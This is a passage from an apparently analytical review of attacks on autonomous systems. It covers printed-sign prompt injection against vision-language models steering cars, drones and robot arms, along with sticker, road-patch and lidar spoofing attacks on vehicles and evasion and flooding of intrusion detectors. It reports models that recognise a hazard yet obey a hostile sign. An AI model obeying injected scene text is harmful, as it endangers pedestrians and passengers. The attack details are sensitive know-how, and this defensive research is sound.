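For the physical test, Burbano and colleagues printed the signs and photographed them with the robotic car's camera under varied lighting and positions. The correct command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o's command was to proceed in 4% of cases. This rose to 88% with a sign on the robot ahead and 93% with a sign beside the path. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with a sign on the robot and 42% with a sign beside the path.

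UC Santa Cruz says that the car drove autonomously in the halls and that the signs overrode its navigation, but the published percentages count the commands that the models gave for photographs, not how often the car crashed.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, relaxed one of the earlier assumptions by designing signs without knowing what the user would ask. They report success rates of 70 to 98% in simulation across ten models, and over 80% on a ground vehicle with a camera. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, tested 12 models on images from smart glasses, which some visually impaired people use to find their way. Their best success rates were 96% in simulation but 60% in real settings. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) skips the camera and gives the text straight to the model, so it treats its success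 rates as an upper bound.

### Recognising the hazard and following the sign

In the hallway test, GPT-4o's written explanation identified the robot ahead and warned that driving forward could cause a collision. GPT-4o then gave the command to proceed because, it explained, the sign suggested it was safe. In one DriveLM example, the model still identified the pedestrians and vehicles but chose to turn left through the crossing because a sign directed it to.

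Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They asked three models to plan how a robot arm should sort fruit and vegetables into baskets, with a printed note in view. The note succeeded in 1,105 trials, and in 99.9% of these the model's explanation mentioned it. Such explanations show that the model had read the note and, in the driving examples, that it had detected the hazard, but they are not a reliable record of how it reached its answer.

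Ordinary evasion attacks make recognition fail, so defences often compare two recognisers and raise an alarm when they disagree. A "Proceed" sign in front of a pedestrian would not trigger that alarm, because both recognisers would correctly detect the pedestrian. A useful check has to compare the proposed action with the scene and block any command to drive forward while someone is in the way.

CloudTrack doesn't fit this account, although attacks on it had the highest success rates. The attacker put the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian sports car, and the model reported that it was the patrol car the operator wanted. The words were a false label rather than a command, and they made the model misidentify the car. A person searching from the air might make the same mistake. Checking the action against the scene would not help either, since following the wrong car doesn't necessarily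 endanger anyone.

### Would this work on a vehicle in service?

Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, asked people in the industry about the findings. Mobileye, which sells driving systems and so has an interest in the answer, said the attack would matter only if a car relied on a single vision-language-action model for all sensing and control. In Mobileye's design, one component proposes a route, a second checks it and a third supplies a fallback. A source at an unnamed self-driving company said that no vision-language model has yet had sole control of a production car. Ling and colleagues also note that such models are currently too slow for safety-critical control loops in cars.

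These replies are convincing when there is a pedestrian in the road. Mobileye gives the example of a majority vote among camera, radar and lidar on whether to brake, and radar and lidar cannot read text. The vote would help less if a sign sent the car the wrong way down an empty one-way street, where there is no obstacle to detect. Mobileye relies on shared maps for that case, which give less weight to a new sign that other cars have ignored. But signs at roadworks are also new, as are the signs that workers hold up to direct traffic.

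Drones may have fewer safeguards than ground vehicles. No shared map shows which roofs are currently free of people, so an emergency landing depends more heavily on the camera. A separate person detector that can reject a landing site would be a sensible addition, though CHAI did not test one.

Chang and colleagues also object that CHAI's driving test has the model decide what the vehicle should do, so the sign doesn't compete with an explicit instruction from the operator. They gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a specific task and asked for a sequence of actions. Text in the scene often influenced fewer than 10% of the plans. This result is only partly reassuring, because the models also ignored useful warnings, and those with better spatial perception followed misleading signs more readily than helpful ones. The tests on physical tasks were also small, with 100 combinations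 of instruction and sign in household scenes.

### Defences published in 2026

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simple defences on photographs of a real workspace, using 20 different notes. The table shows how often the notes succeeded:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Prompt tells the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
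| Same model checks the plan in a second query | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Software masks all text before the model sees the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without a defence, success rates varied widely between notes. Notes that claimed authority, such as a supposed safety protocol, succeeded in 57 to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini. Generic labels and a neutral greeting never succeeded. Notes succeeded more often when the operator's command stated the sorting rule, apparently because there was then a rule to rewrite.

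Nobody adapted the notes to the defences, so the low rates are little evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker who knows which one is in place. Masking has a more basic limit, because a car that cannot read text loses much of the information on road signs. Masking may also miss attacks that contain no legible words. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents (2026)*, a survey, lists one called TRAP that uses a printed patch to hijack a robot model's chain of reasoning.

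More selective defences try to keep the useful signs. Li and colleagues score each piece of text for suspicious content and mask only high-risk text. Chang and colleagues separate perception from decision-making and use other model instances to check whether a sign is reliable before the planner acts on it. They report that this keeps over 95% of helpful cues and cuts the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%, whereas six existing defences discarded too many helpful cues. They also claim a mathematical guarantee based on randomised smoothing, but such guarantees normally cover small changes to pixels, which would not include a differently worded sign.

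Burbano and colleagues argue that authenticating the writer of an instruction works only where designers can list the trusted parties in advance, such as the members of a household. On a public street, a car may need to obey a stranger who waves it away from an accident.

The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection can probably never be ruled out completely. If so, designers have to limit what a hijacked model can do. *From bits to atoms (2026)* recommends against letting language models control actuators directly. *AuthGuard-R (2026)* goes further and assumes that the planner and everything it reads may be hostile.

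A safety check on the planner's commands still passes commands that are safe but wrong, such as following the decoy car. It also cannot prevent harm from inaction or delay. *AuthGuard-R* cites attacks in which false but plausible warnings keep a robot stopped, and *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems (2026)* studies text that makes a model reason for longer and respond late. Waiting is more dangerous for a drone with a failing battery, which has to land somewhere, than for a delivery robot, which can stay on the pavement until someone removes the sign.

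## Autonomous ground vehicles: signs, lanes and lidar

Cars that recognise signs, lanes and obstacles mostly use neural networks trained only for those tasks. These networks can't follow written instructions, so an attacker has to make them miss something real or detect something that isn't there.

### How a vehicle perceives the road

A self-driving car typically carries cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras capture colours, markings and text, but they measure distance inaccurately and perform poorly in low light. Lidar fires infrared laser pulses in many directions and times the reflections to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar uses radio waves to measure speed directly and works in rain and fog, but it can't resolve fine detail.

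Neural networks turn sensor data into lists of objects, and fusion software combines either the data or the lists. In early fusion, one network receives camera and lidar data together. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector and the software matches up the results. A tracker then links detections from one frame to the next. It usually waits for several detections before it reports a new object, and it keeps an object briefly after the sensors lose it. Localisation software works out the car's position, partly by comparing lidar scans with a stored map. The planner uses all this to choose a path and a speed, which the control software turns into steering and braking. Driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars are simpler, sometimes relying on a single camera, and the driver has to supervise them.

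In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on this chain. In 41 of the studies, the attacker changes what a sensor receives, and only six involve attacks on fusion. Most of the evidence comes from recorded data or simulation rather than from vehicles on a road.

### Stickers on traffic signs

The well-known 2018 sticker experiments fooled research models rather than actual cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car's perception system in real driving. It did not establish how many other cars had the same weakness.

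Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from popular brands in the United States. They reproduced three published methods for making a sign undetectable, including the one from 2018, and used each to design stickers against two public detection networks. They didn't know the cars' internals, so every attack depended on transfer from those networks to the cars' own systems. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise a 25 mph speed limit sign, which made 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker.

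In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign in all three runs. In the other two, both involving the stop sign and the same car, it missed the sign in all three. The attacks' overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to models the attacker didn't know. One of the three methods had fooled a commercial car in its own paper, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

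Three failed runs are weak evidence about any one combination, since they are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%. Eighty-four failures across 28 combinations are stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but they count all sales of the brands involved, so the estimate holds only if every model of a brand uses the same system.

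### Cars that remember a sign

To find out why the stickers failed, Wang and colleagues displayed a sign in front of each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars had stored the sign's type and location, and they discarded the record only after passing that location.

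Memory makes signs harder to hide, because one moment of recognition anywhere on the approach is enough to defeat the attack. It also makes false signs more effective, because the attacker needs only one moment of success. Wang and colleagues express this in two formulas. They divide the approach into n equal stretches of road and measure f_i, the share of frames in which the attack works in stretch i:

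$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)} \qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

The car gets d/(vt) chances to memorise a sign, where d is the distance at which it can first detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to memorise a sign. With five chances and an attack that works in half the frames, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and showing a false one succeeds 97%.

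The formulas change the ranking of published attacks. One of the three methods has both a hiding version and a false-sign version. When Wang and colleagues applied it to research models that the attacker didn't know, hiding worked in 39% of frames, but they estimate that it would succeed on only 12% of approaches, compared with 64% for the false sign. The tests on real cars covered only hiding, so the 6.7% figure doesn't show how those cars would respond to false signs. But an attacker who wants a car to read a false speed limit can print an ordinary speed limit sign, so the optimised version is useful only if people must not recognise it as a sign.

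A simpler explanation than memory for the stickers' failures may be that the networks in the cars differ too much from the public ones used to design the stickers. Memory is probably not the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six stickers and the car fooled by two of them has it.

The test conditions also favoured the cars. For safety, they approached the sign at 5 mph from about 50 m, which gave them about 22 seconds to recognise it, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph.

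The hiding formula can also make an attack look less dangerous than it is, because it counts any recognition of the sign, however late, as a failure for the attacker. When the attacker knew the model, stickers made with the 2018 method hid a stop sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 m but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m. The formula gives this attack a success rate of 6.6%. A car at 30 mph needs roughly 13 m to brake, so it could not stop in time if it first recognised the sign at 8 m. In the tested cars, the dashboard icon would be missing or late, but the driver could still see the sign. A car that brakes for signs by itself could end up in the middle of a junction if it recognised the sign late.

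### A patch on the road surface

Automated lane centring keeps a car in the middle of its lane. A network estimates the position of the lane lines from the camera image, and a controller continuously steers toward the centre. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), the attacker lays a patch on the road that looks like dirt but makes the estimated lines bend to one side.

This was an early attempt to attack a driving system in a closed loop. Because the view changes as the car drifts, the researchers optimised the patch over a sequence of frames and accounted for how the attack would move the car. A preliminary version, *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), reported that a car could leave its lane in as little as 1.3 seconds.

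The car's own limits might not prevent this. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m to spare on each side. To cross that distance in 1.3 seconds, it has to accelerate sideways at about 1.1 m/s², roughly a tenth of gravity. Drivers exceed that in ordinary bends, so a limit on sharp steering would have to be very strict to stop it. A supervising driver who takes two seconds to react would also be too late.

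The researchers evaluated the patch on a production lane-centring system in 80 scenarios taken from real drives. To study the consequences, they ran the driving software in a simulator and injected recorded effects of the attack into a real vehicle. They report collisions in every one of these tests, including some with automatic emergency braking on. Emergency braking reacts to obstacles ahead, and a car drifting toward a barrier or an oncoming lane may have none directly ahead until the last moment.

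The results are strong evidence that a wrong lane estimate can cause a crash before anything intervenes. They are weaker evidence that the patch would work on a real road, because the tests injected recorded effects and didn't require a camera to capture the patch through glare, shadow and traffic ahead. An attacker would also have to lay the patch on a road in use without anyone removing it.

### How false returns add and remove points

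Lidar calculates the distance to a surface from the time Δt between firing a pulse and receiving its reflection:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

where c is the speed of light. A reflection from a car 30 m away arrives after 200 nanoseconds, and an error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 cm. The sensor can't easily tell its own reflected pulse from another pulse of the same wavelength. If someone else's laser pulse arrives at the right moment and is stronger than the genuine reflection, the sensor records a point where there is nothing.

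This weakness allows two attacks. To inject an object, the attacker times a group of pulses so that the false points form a shape. To remove an object, the attacker overwrites the genuine points, either scattering them at random or moving them so close to the sensor that its software discards them as unreliable. *You Can't See Me* (2022) developed the second form of removal. The attacker doesn't need to fool a neural network in either case, because the data is already wrong when the network receives it.

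Early lidar spoofers could inject too few points to imitate a real car, which reflects many more over a much wider angle. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) first replayed simple false signals against the perception software of Baidu Apollo, an open driving platform, and produced no false obstacles. It then optimised the few available points to exploit weaknesses in Apollo's neural network. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) puts the success rate of that method at 75%. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) described an attack that requires no knowledge of the network and aims to place a fake vehicle 5 to 8 m ahead, close enough to trigger hard braking.

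Some attacks on lidar need no laser. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an object that, when placed on a car's roof, hid the car from lidar detection 80% of the time. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) disturbed the sensor's electronics with electromagnetic interference. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors. Lidar calculates positions as if each pulse travels in a straight line, so a mirror can make an object appear in the wrong place or send the pulse away and leave a gap. Mirrors need no power or timing, but the researchers tested them only at low speed, in clear weather and with one family of spinning lidars.

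### What newer sensors block

Nearly all the early laser experiments used the Velodyne VLP-16, a lidar from 2016. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) compared nine lidars, six of them from a newer generation. Using better optics and electronics than earlier attacks, they injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16, up from about 200. A car just ahead produces roughly 2,000 points, so they could fake a whole car or pedestrian, accurate to about 10 cm within one frame, without exploiting any flaw in the detection network. This undermines defences that expect a fake object to contain suspiciously few points.

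The VLP-16 was also the only sensor on which the researchers could draw a chosen shape. Many newer lidars randomize the timing of their pulses, so an attacker can't predict when to reply. Others use fingerprinting, sending pulses in a pattern and rejecting replies that don't match it. On newer sensors, the attack produced anything from 28 scattered points to about 19,000. Even an older Velodyne model resisted the attack, because it fires two pulses at once and any false reply affects both. In Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* (2024), Sato says chosen patterns work only on first-generation lidars. This is true, but it makes the weakness sound more widespread than the measurements show.

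Attacks that remove genuine points from a lidar's output also worked on newer-generation sensors. The attacker can flood the sensor with pulses without knowing its timing. Sato and colleagues removed more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 m, enough to hide five cars. Fingerprinting, which manufacturers had introduced to stop lidars from interfering with one another, reduced the effect considerably. A more elaborate fingerprint would need more laser power, so manufacturers would have to either accept a shorter range or risk harming people's eyes.

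### Lidar attacks on moving vehicles

According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), laser spoofing is hard to sustain against a moving vehicle because it requires precise aim, tight timing and continuous contact with the sensor. Experiments supported this view until recently, as none had worked on a vehicle moving faster than 5 km/h.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a roadside device that finds and follows a lidar automatically. An infrared camera detected the sensor at 100 m or more by picking up its laser light, whereas an ordinary camera had failed to detect it at 10 m. On a private road, a human driver took a car with a roof-mounted lidar past a pedestrian standing 2 m beside the lane. The researchers made four runs at each speed from 10 to 60 km/h and recorded how often the detection software missed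 the pedestrian.

They tested a newer lidar without fingerprinting and one with it, and had designed a stronger attack for the one with fingerprinting. The table shows how often the software missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h. The figures without an attack are 100% minus the published detection rates.

| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting, no attack | No fingerprinting, attack | Fingerprinting, no attack | Fingerprinting, attack |
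|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The result for the first sensor is convincing. Between 10 and 40 m, the software always detected the pedestrian without an attack and almost never did during one. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 m to brake, excluding reaction time, so the software detects the pedestrian again only when it is too late to stop, or nearly too late. Speed had little effect on the attack.

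The result for the fingerprinting sensor is convincing only beyond 40 m. At 20 to 30 m the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack, and in the last 10 m it did better under attack. This suggests a poor match between this sensor and this detector, or too few runs. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop to their device failing to pick up the lidar's signal in some scans. They may be right, but the figures don't rule out the detector's own failures as the cause.

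A closed-loop test used a small self-driving platform running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Travelling at 5 km/h, the platform stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into the car under the removal attack. Its obstacle detector grouped nearby lidar points with a conventional algorithm instead of a neural network. In a second test, at 15 km/h, a false wall made the platform stop and stay stopped for as long as the attack lasted. That attack needs a predictable scan, so it wouldn't work on lidars with random timing.

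For safety reasons, no experiment has yet combined high speed, automatic driving and a hidden obstacle in the vehicle's path. The test road was straight and flat, the team knew the lidar's height in advance, and they describe their equipment as costly. The difficulty of aiming at a fast vehicle is no longer a strong objection to these attacks, but the cost of the equipment and the choice of road still limit who could carry them out and where.

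A lidar under a removal attack produces a distinctive random pattern, which Sato and colleagues think a vehicle could easily detect. Deciding how to respond is harder, and they suggest slowing down, as people do in poor visibility. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) tries to recover the scene instead. Genuine and false points look alike once the sensor has converted its signal into points, so the method works from the full signal that each pulse returns.

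### Does sensor fusion solve the problem?

A camera would still record the inflatable car that the lidar missed. Sixteen of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed propose sensor fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they describe. This defence relies on the assumption that an attacker can't mislead every sensor at once.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested that assumption with a single object. An object's shape determines both where lidar pulses land on it and how it looks to a camera, so they searched for a shape that would make a fusion system miss the object altogether. Improving an attack step by step requires smooth functions, and neither sensor's processing is smooth, so they had to design a way around those stages. They then 3D-printed the object and captured it with real cameras and lidars.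 They report that the attack worked from different vehicle positions and transferred between fusion algorithms.

Khan and colleagues also describe work by Zhu and colleagues on objects that mislead camera, lidar and radar at the same time. The attacker must leave such an object in the road, where a driver or road worker can see it, but it needs no power, aiming or timing.

Attackers can also exploit the rule that matches one sensor's results with another's. In a typical late-fusion system, the software projects a lidar box onto the camera image and accepts the match if the two boxes overlap enough. Because projection discards distance, a false lidar object placed along the line of sight to a real car can overlap with the camera's box for that car, and both sensors then appear to agree on an object at the wrong distance. Hallyburton and colleagues introduced this as the frustum attack, named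 after the cone-shaped region behind each box in the image. Khan and colleagues simulated a different attack, which coordinates an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false lidar points. They tested it only digitally, so nobody knows how hard it would be to synchronize the laser and the false points on a road.

As with drones, the benefit of a second sensor depends on what the software does when sensors disagree. Braking whenever any sensor reports an obstacle defeats an attack that hides the obstacle from lidar alone, though not Cao and colleagues' object, which camera and lidar both miss. But a car that brakes hard on a motorway for a false obstacle may cause a collision, whereas a drone can usually hover with little harm. Car designers therefore have more reason to require sensors to agree before the car brakes hard, which loses some of the protection against hidden obstacles.

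Sato and colleagues take the crash in the Autoware test as evidence that self-driving vehicles rely heavily on lidar, but the crash doesn't settle the question, because the only obstacle detector they describe on the platform uses lidar. A commercial robotaxi, with more sensors and private countermeasures, could behave differently.

### From missed detections to collisions

Most published success rates count frames or detections, which can overstate or understate the risk of a collision. Another review with the same short title, *SoK* (2025), traces each type of attack to its physical result and lists the conditions required. A lidar removal attack causes a collision only if lidar dominates the sensor fusion, the attack persists and the hidden object is close. If any of these conditions is unmet, the frame-level rate overstates the risk.

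The tracker can also help an attacker who wants to hide something, because designers often make it wait for repeated detections to suppress false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a lidar takes ten frames per second and the attack hides a pedestrian in 96% of them between 30 and 20 m. A car at 60 km/h covers those 10 m in six frames. If the failures are independent, there is a 22% chance that at least one frame shows the pedestrian, so a planner that brakes on a single detection would have some chance of stopping. If the tracker waits for two detections in a row, the chance that it registers the pedestrian in those six frames falls below 1%.

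An attack that creates false obstacles may have a low average success rate over a whole approach and still make the vehicle detect a nonexistent wall for a few consecutive frames. Sato and colleagues point out that a few frames can be enough to cause hard braking. Whether anyone is hurt then depends on the vehicle behind, which none of these tests included.

The attacks described here are all researchers' experiments, and crash statistics don't show how often attacks happen on real roads. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but that figure doesn't separate out attacks.

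### Off-road and military vehicles

Khan and colleagues restricted their review to road vehicles because other robots use different sensors and software. The success rates above therefore may not hold for a military truck on a forest track, though some of the same physics applies.

An autonomous vehicle driving off-road has to decide which ground it can cross, with no lane lines and few signs for an attacker to alter. Tall grass reflects lidar pulses much as a low wall does, but a truck can drive through the grass and not the wall. A ditch may produce no reflections, so software that treats missing points as free space would mistake it for clear ground, as it would an object that an attacker has hidden with a laser. Treating missing points as danger is safer, but then anyone who can remove points can stop the vehicle.

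Where detailed maps are scarce and an opponent may be jamming satellite navigation, a vehicle can estimate its movement by matching each lidar scan to earlier ones. Attacks on localisation therefore matter more there than in a city with good maps. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes itself as the first practical lidar spoofing attack on the localisation of self-driving vehicles, and *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) aims to make such attacks work in any environment. An error of a few metres could put a car in the wrong lane or a truck off the edge of a track.

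A military opponent also has more freedom. Someone attacking a car on a public street usually has to avoid attention and leave the road usable for others, but a military opponent can dig, block a route, hang netting or fill the air with smoke without caring who notices. Much of this would also stop a human driver. An optimised object is worth using only where it achieves something a trench can't, such as leading a vehicle onto ground that its crew would have avoided.

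The infrared camera in the moving-vehicle tests found lidars from 100 m away by the light they emit, and an opponent with similar equipment could use that light to locate the vehicle. Cameras give off no such signal, but they measure distance poorly and need light. A commander may therefore want to switch the lidar off where an attack is most likely, which leaves the fusion software with one sensor fewer.

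Stopping when sensors disagree is also a poor fallback for a supply truck. A robotaxi that stops causes a traffic jam that a remote operator can sort out, but a supply truck that stops on a narrow track blocks every vehicle behind it and becomes an easy target. An attacker may therefore only need to produce one convincing false obstacle.

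## Intrusion detection with machine learning

An intrusion detection system monitors a network, or the equipment attached to it, and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. A missed intrusion gives the intruder time to learn how a plant or a drone works before sending it a false command. It rarely causes harm within seconds, as a vehicle's failure to detect a pedestrian can.

Traditional systems compare traffic with written descriptions of known attacks. Machine learning offers two other designs. A classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks and normal traffic. An anomaly detector learns only from normal operation and flags whatever departs from it. Recent measurements give reason to doubt that anomaly detectors can catch previously unseen attacks, which is the usual argument for using them.

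### From packets to an alarm

A recorder on the network captures packets, and software groups the packets of one conversation into a flow and summarises each flow as a row of features. CICFlowMeter, a widely used tool, computes about 80 features, including the number of packets in each direction and the time between packets. A flow-based model receives only this row, not the packets, and turns it into a score. The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms.

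Without labelled attacks, an anomaly detector has to get its score another way. Many use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. After training on normal data, it reproduces normal inputs well and unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as the score:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

Here x̂ is the network's reconstruction of x, and n is the number of features. Engineers might set the threshold so that 99.5% of the training data falls below it.

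On a drone, the detector shares limited power and memory with the flight software. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends splitting detection between the drone, nearby edge computers and the ground station. It also warns that a patrolling drone's own movement can cause false alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a network carries a million flows a day, ten of them malicious. The detector catches 99% of malicious flows and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal ones. It produces about ten true alarms and a thousand false ones:

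$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{10 \times 0.99}{10 \times 0.99 + 999{,}990 \times 0.001} \approx 1\%$$

Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one alarm every ten days on average. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.001%.

Benchmarks don't show this problem because attacks make up far too much of their traffic. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested detectors on 40,000 normal flows and about 14,600 malicious ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That gives about 400 false alarms, so 97% of alarms are real. On the network in the example, the same detector would raise 10,000 false alarms a day, and only one alarm in a thousand would be real.

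The false-alarm load also depends on how often a detector makes a decision. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) considers industrial detectors that score a plant's sensor readings every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. At that frequency, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29. A control room may therefore be able to handle a rate that would overwhelm a network security team, whose detectors make many more decisions a day.

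Counting flows somewhat overstates the problem, because one attack often produces many flows and software can group related alarms into a single case for an analyst to investigate.

### Hiding and flooding

An attacker can hide by keeping malicious activity below the threshold or by flooding the analysts with alarms. If analysts have time to examine 100 of the 1,010 daily alarms, chosen at random, they have about a 65% chance of examining at least one of the ten real ones. If the attacker triggers another 9,000 alarms, that chance drops to about 10%.

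Flooding is technically easier than hiding, because the decoy traffic only has to look like an attack, not accomplish one. A sudden tenfold increase in alarms would alert analysts that something is wrong. A slow increase is more dangerous, because analysts may respond by raising the threshold or muting a type of alarm, which leaves a gap the attacker can use later.

A language model could summarise alarms and sort them by urgency. Khanfor and colleagues list language models among the research directions for drone intrusion detection. But alarms often contain text the attacker wrote, such as a requested web address or a file name, so prompt injection could work here as it does with road signs. A model that can only reorder the queue can do less damage than one that can close alarms, although a real alarm at the bottom of a long queue may still go unread.

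### Altered features and altered traffic

Many evasion studies ignore the problem-space constraints on network traffic. They adjust the features of a malicious flow until the classifier labels it normal, without checking whether any sequence of packets could produce those features.

Some features of a network flow determine others. For example, a flow that carries 10,000 bytes in two seconds must have a rate of 5,000 bytes per second. Zaro checked eight such relationships after altering flows with standard attack methods. On average, 74 to 93% of the altered flows violated a given relationship, and the smallest changes caused violations almost as often as the largest. Zaro then repeated the attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step, and the detection rates hardly changed. An attack result therefore can't be dismissed just because the altered flows have inconsistent features.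 But real traffic must satisfy many more than these eight relationships, so the recalculated flows may still be impossible to send.

Pierazzi and colleagues describe two ways to search for an attack that works on the real object. The attacker can start with a change in features that would fool the model and look for a real modification that comes close to it, or start with modifications that preserve the object's function and keep those that lower the model's score. A study that does neither tests only how the classifier responds to altered feature values, which is useful for comparing models but doesn't show what an intruder could do.

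An attacker also controls only one side of a network connection. Zaro therefore allowed changes to 42 of 82 features, mostly those that describe what the attacker's machine sends and when, and kept the victim's replies unchanged. An exact search showed that at least 99.8% of malicious flows could not evade a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, when the changes at most roughly doubled a typical feature. Zaro suggests that the trees rely on features the attacker couldn't alter, but did not verify this. If so, the choice of features may protect a detector as much as the choice of model.

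In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021), Apruzzese and colleagues argue that much of the literature assumes an attacker who knows the detector completely or can query it freely. In practice, an intruder usually can't see the detector's output, and each failed attempt may set off an alarm.

### Faults in the public datasets

Companies rarely publish their network traffic, so researchers rely on a few public datasets. CIC-IDS2017, one of the most popular, contains about 2.8 million flows recorded over five days on a test network, with 14 types of attack. *Hybrid Topological Data Analysis and LSTM Networks for Enhanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) still calls it a top standard and cites accuracies above 98%. But the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists many user-reported errors in CIC-IDS2017 and its 2018 successor, including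 duplicated packets, wrongly assembled flows, incoherent timestamps and labelling mistakes.

Duplicates inflate accuracy because researchers often split flows at random into training and test sets. If identical flows end up in both, a model can do well by memorising them. Zaro used a corrected release of the dataset and still had to remove about 385,000 exact duplicates, 18% of the flows. Even after that, a random split can put nearly identical flows from one attack session in both sets.

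Some attack types are also very rare. After cleaning, only 104 web attack flows remained, which left 32 for each test, so each missed flow lowers the detection rate by three percentage points.

Wrong labels can also produce near-perfect scores. *Machine Learning for Network-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) reports almost 100% on every metric for one set of labels in another dataset, CIDDS-001, and treats this as a sign of overfitting. Those labels mark all web traffic from one server as "unknown" or "suspicious", whether or not it belongs to an attack, so a model could learn the labelling rule without learning anything about attacks.

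Papers that name the same dataset may not use the same data. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that some leave out whole classes of traffic, which makes their scores hard to compare. Accuracy is also a poor measure, because a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.999% accurate on a network with ten malicious flows in a million.

### Attacks missing from the training data

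Zaro also trained each classifier with one family of attacks left out, such as port scans or password guessing, and then tested it on that family. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate. The figures for unseen families are averages over six families, while those for known attacks pool all malicious flows, most of them from denial-of-service attacks. "Altered" refers to known attacks modified using the most effective method tried, with the same limits on changes as before. The second dataset is a corrected version of the 2018 successor.

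| Classifier | Known attacks | Known attacks, altered | Unseen family | Unseen family, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% | 83.3% |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% | 71.0% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% | 28.5% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% | not tested |

Giving each family equal weight lowers the rates for altered attacks to 84.7% for the convolutional network and 88.4% for the transformer, but both remain far above the rates for unseen families.

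Every classifier detected one type of flooding attack that was missing from its training data, probably because the data included a similar type. Port scans were much harder to detect. The random forest caught over 80% of them in two of five training runs and about a quarter in the other three. Whether it detected a new kind of attack depended partly on which flows the random sampling had selected.

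The two anomaly detectors in the study did worse than any of the classifiers. An isolation forest caught 10.5% of the attack flows, averaged over families, and an autoencoder caught 4.6%. Both gave most attacks higher anomaly scores than most normal flows, but normal traffic includes many odd, harmless flows. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an attack raises an alarm only if it scores higher than 99% of normal traffic, and most attacks did not.

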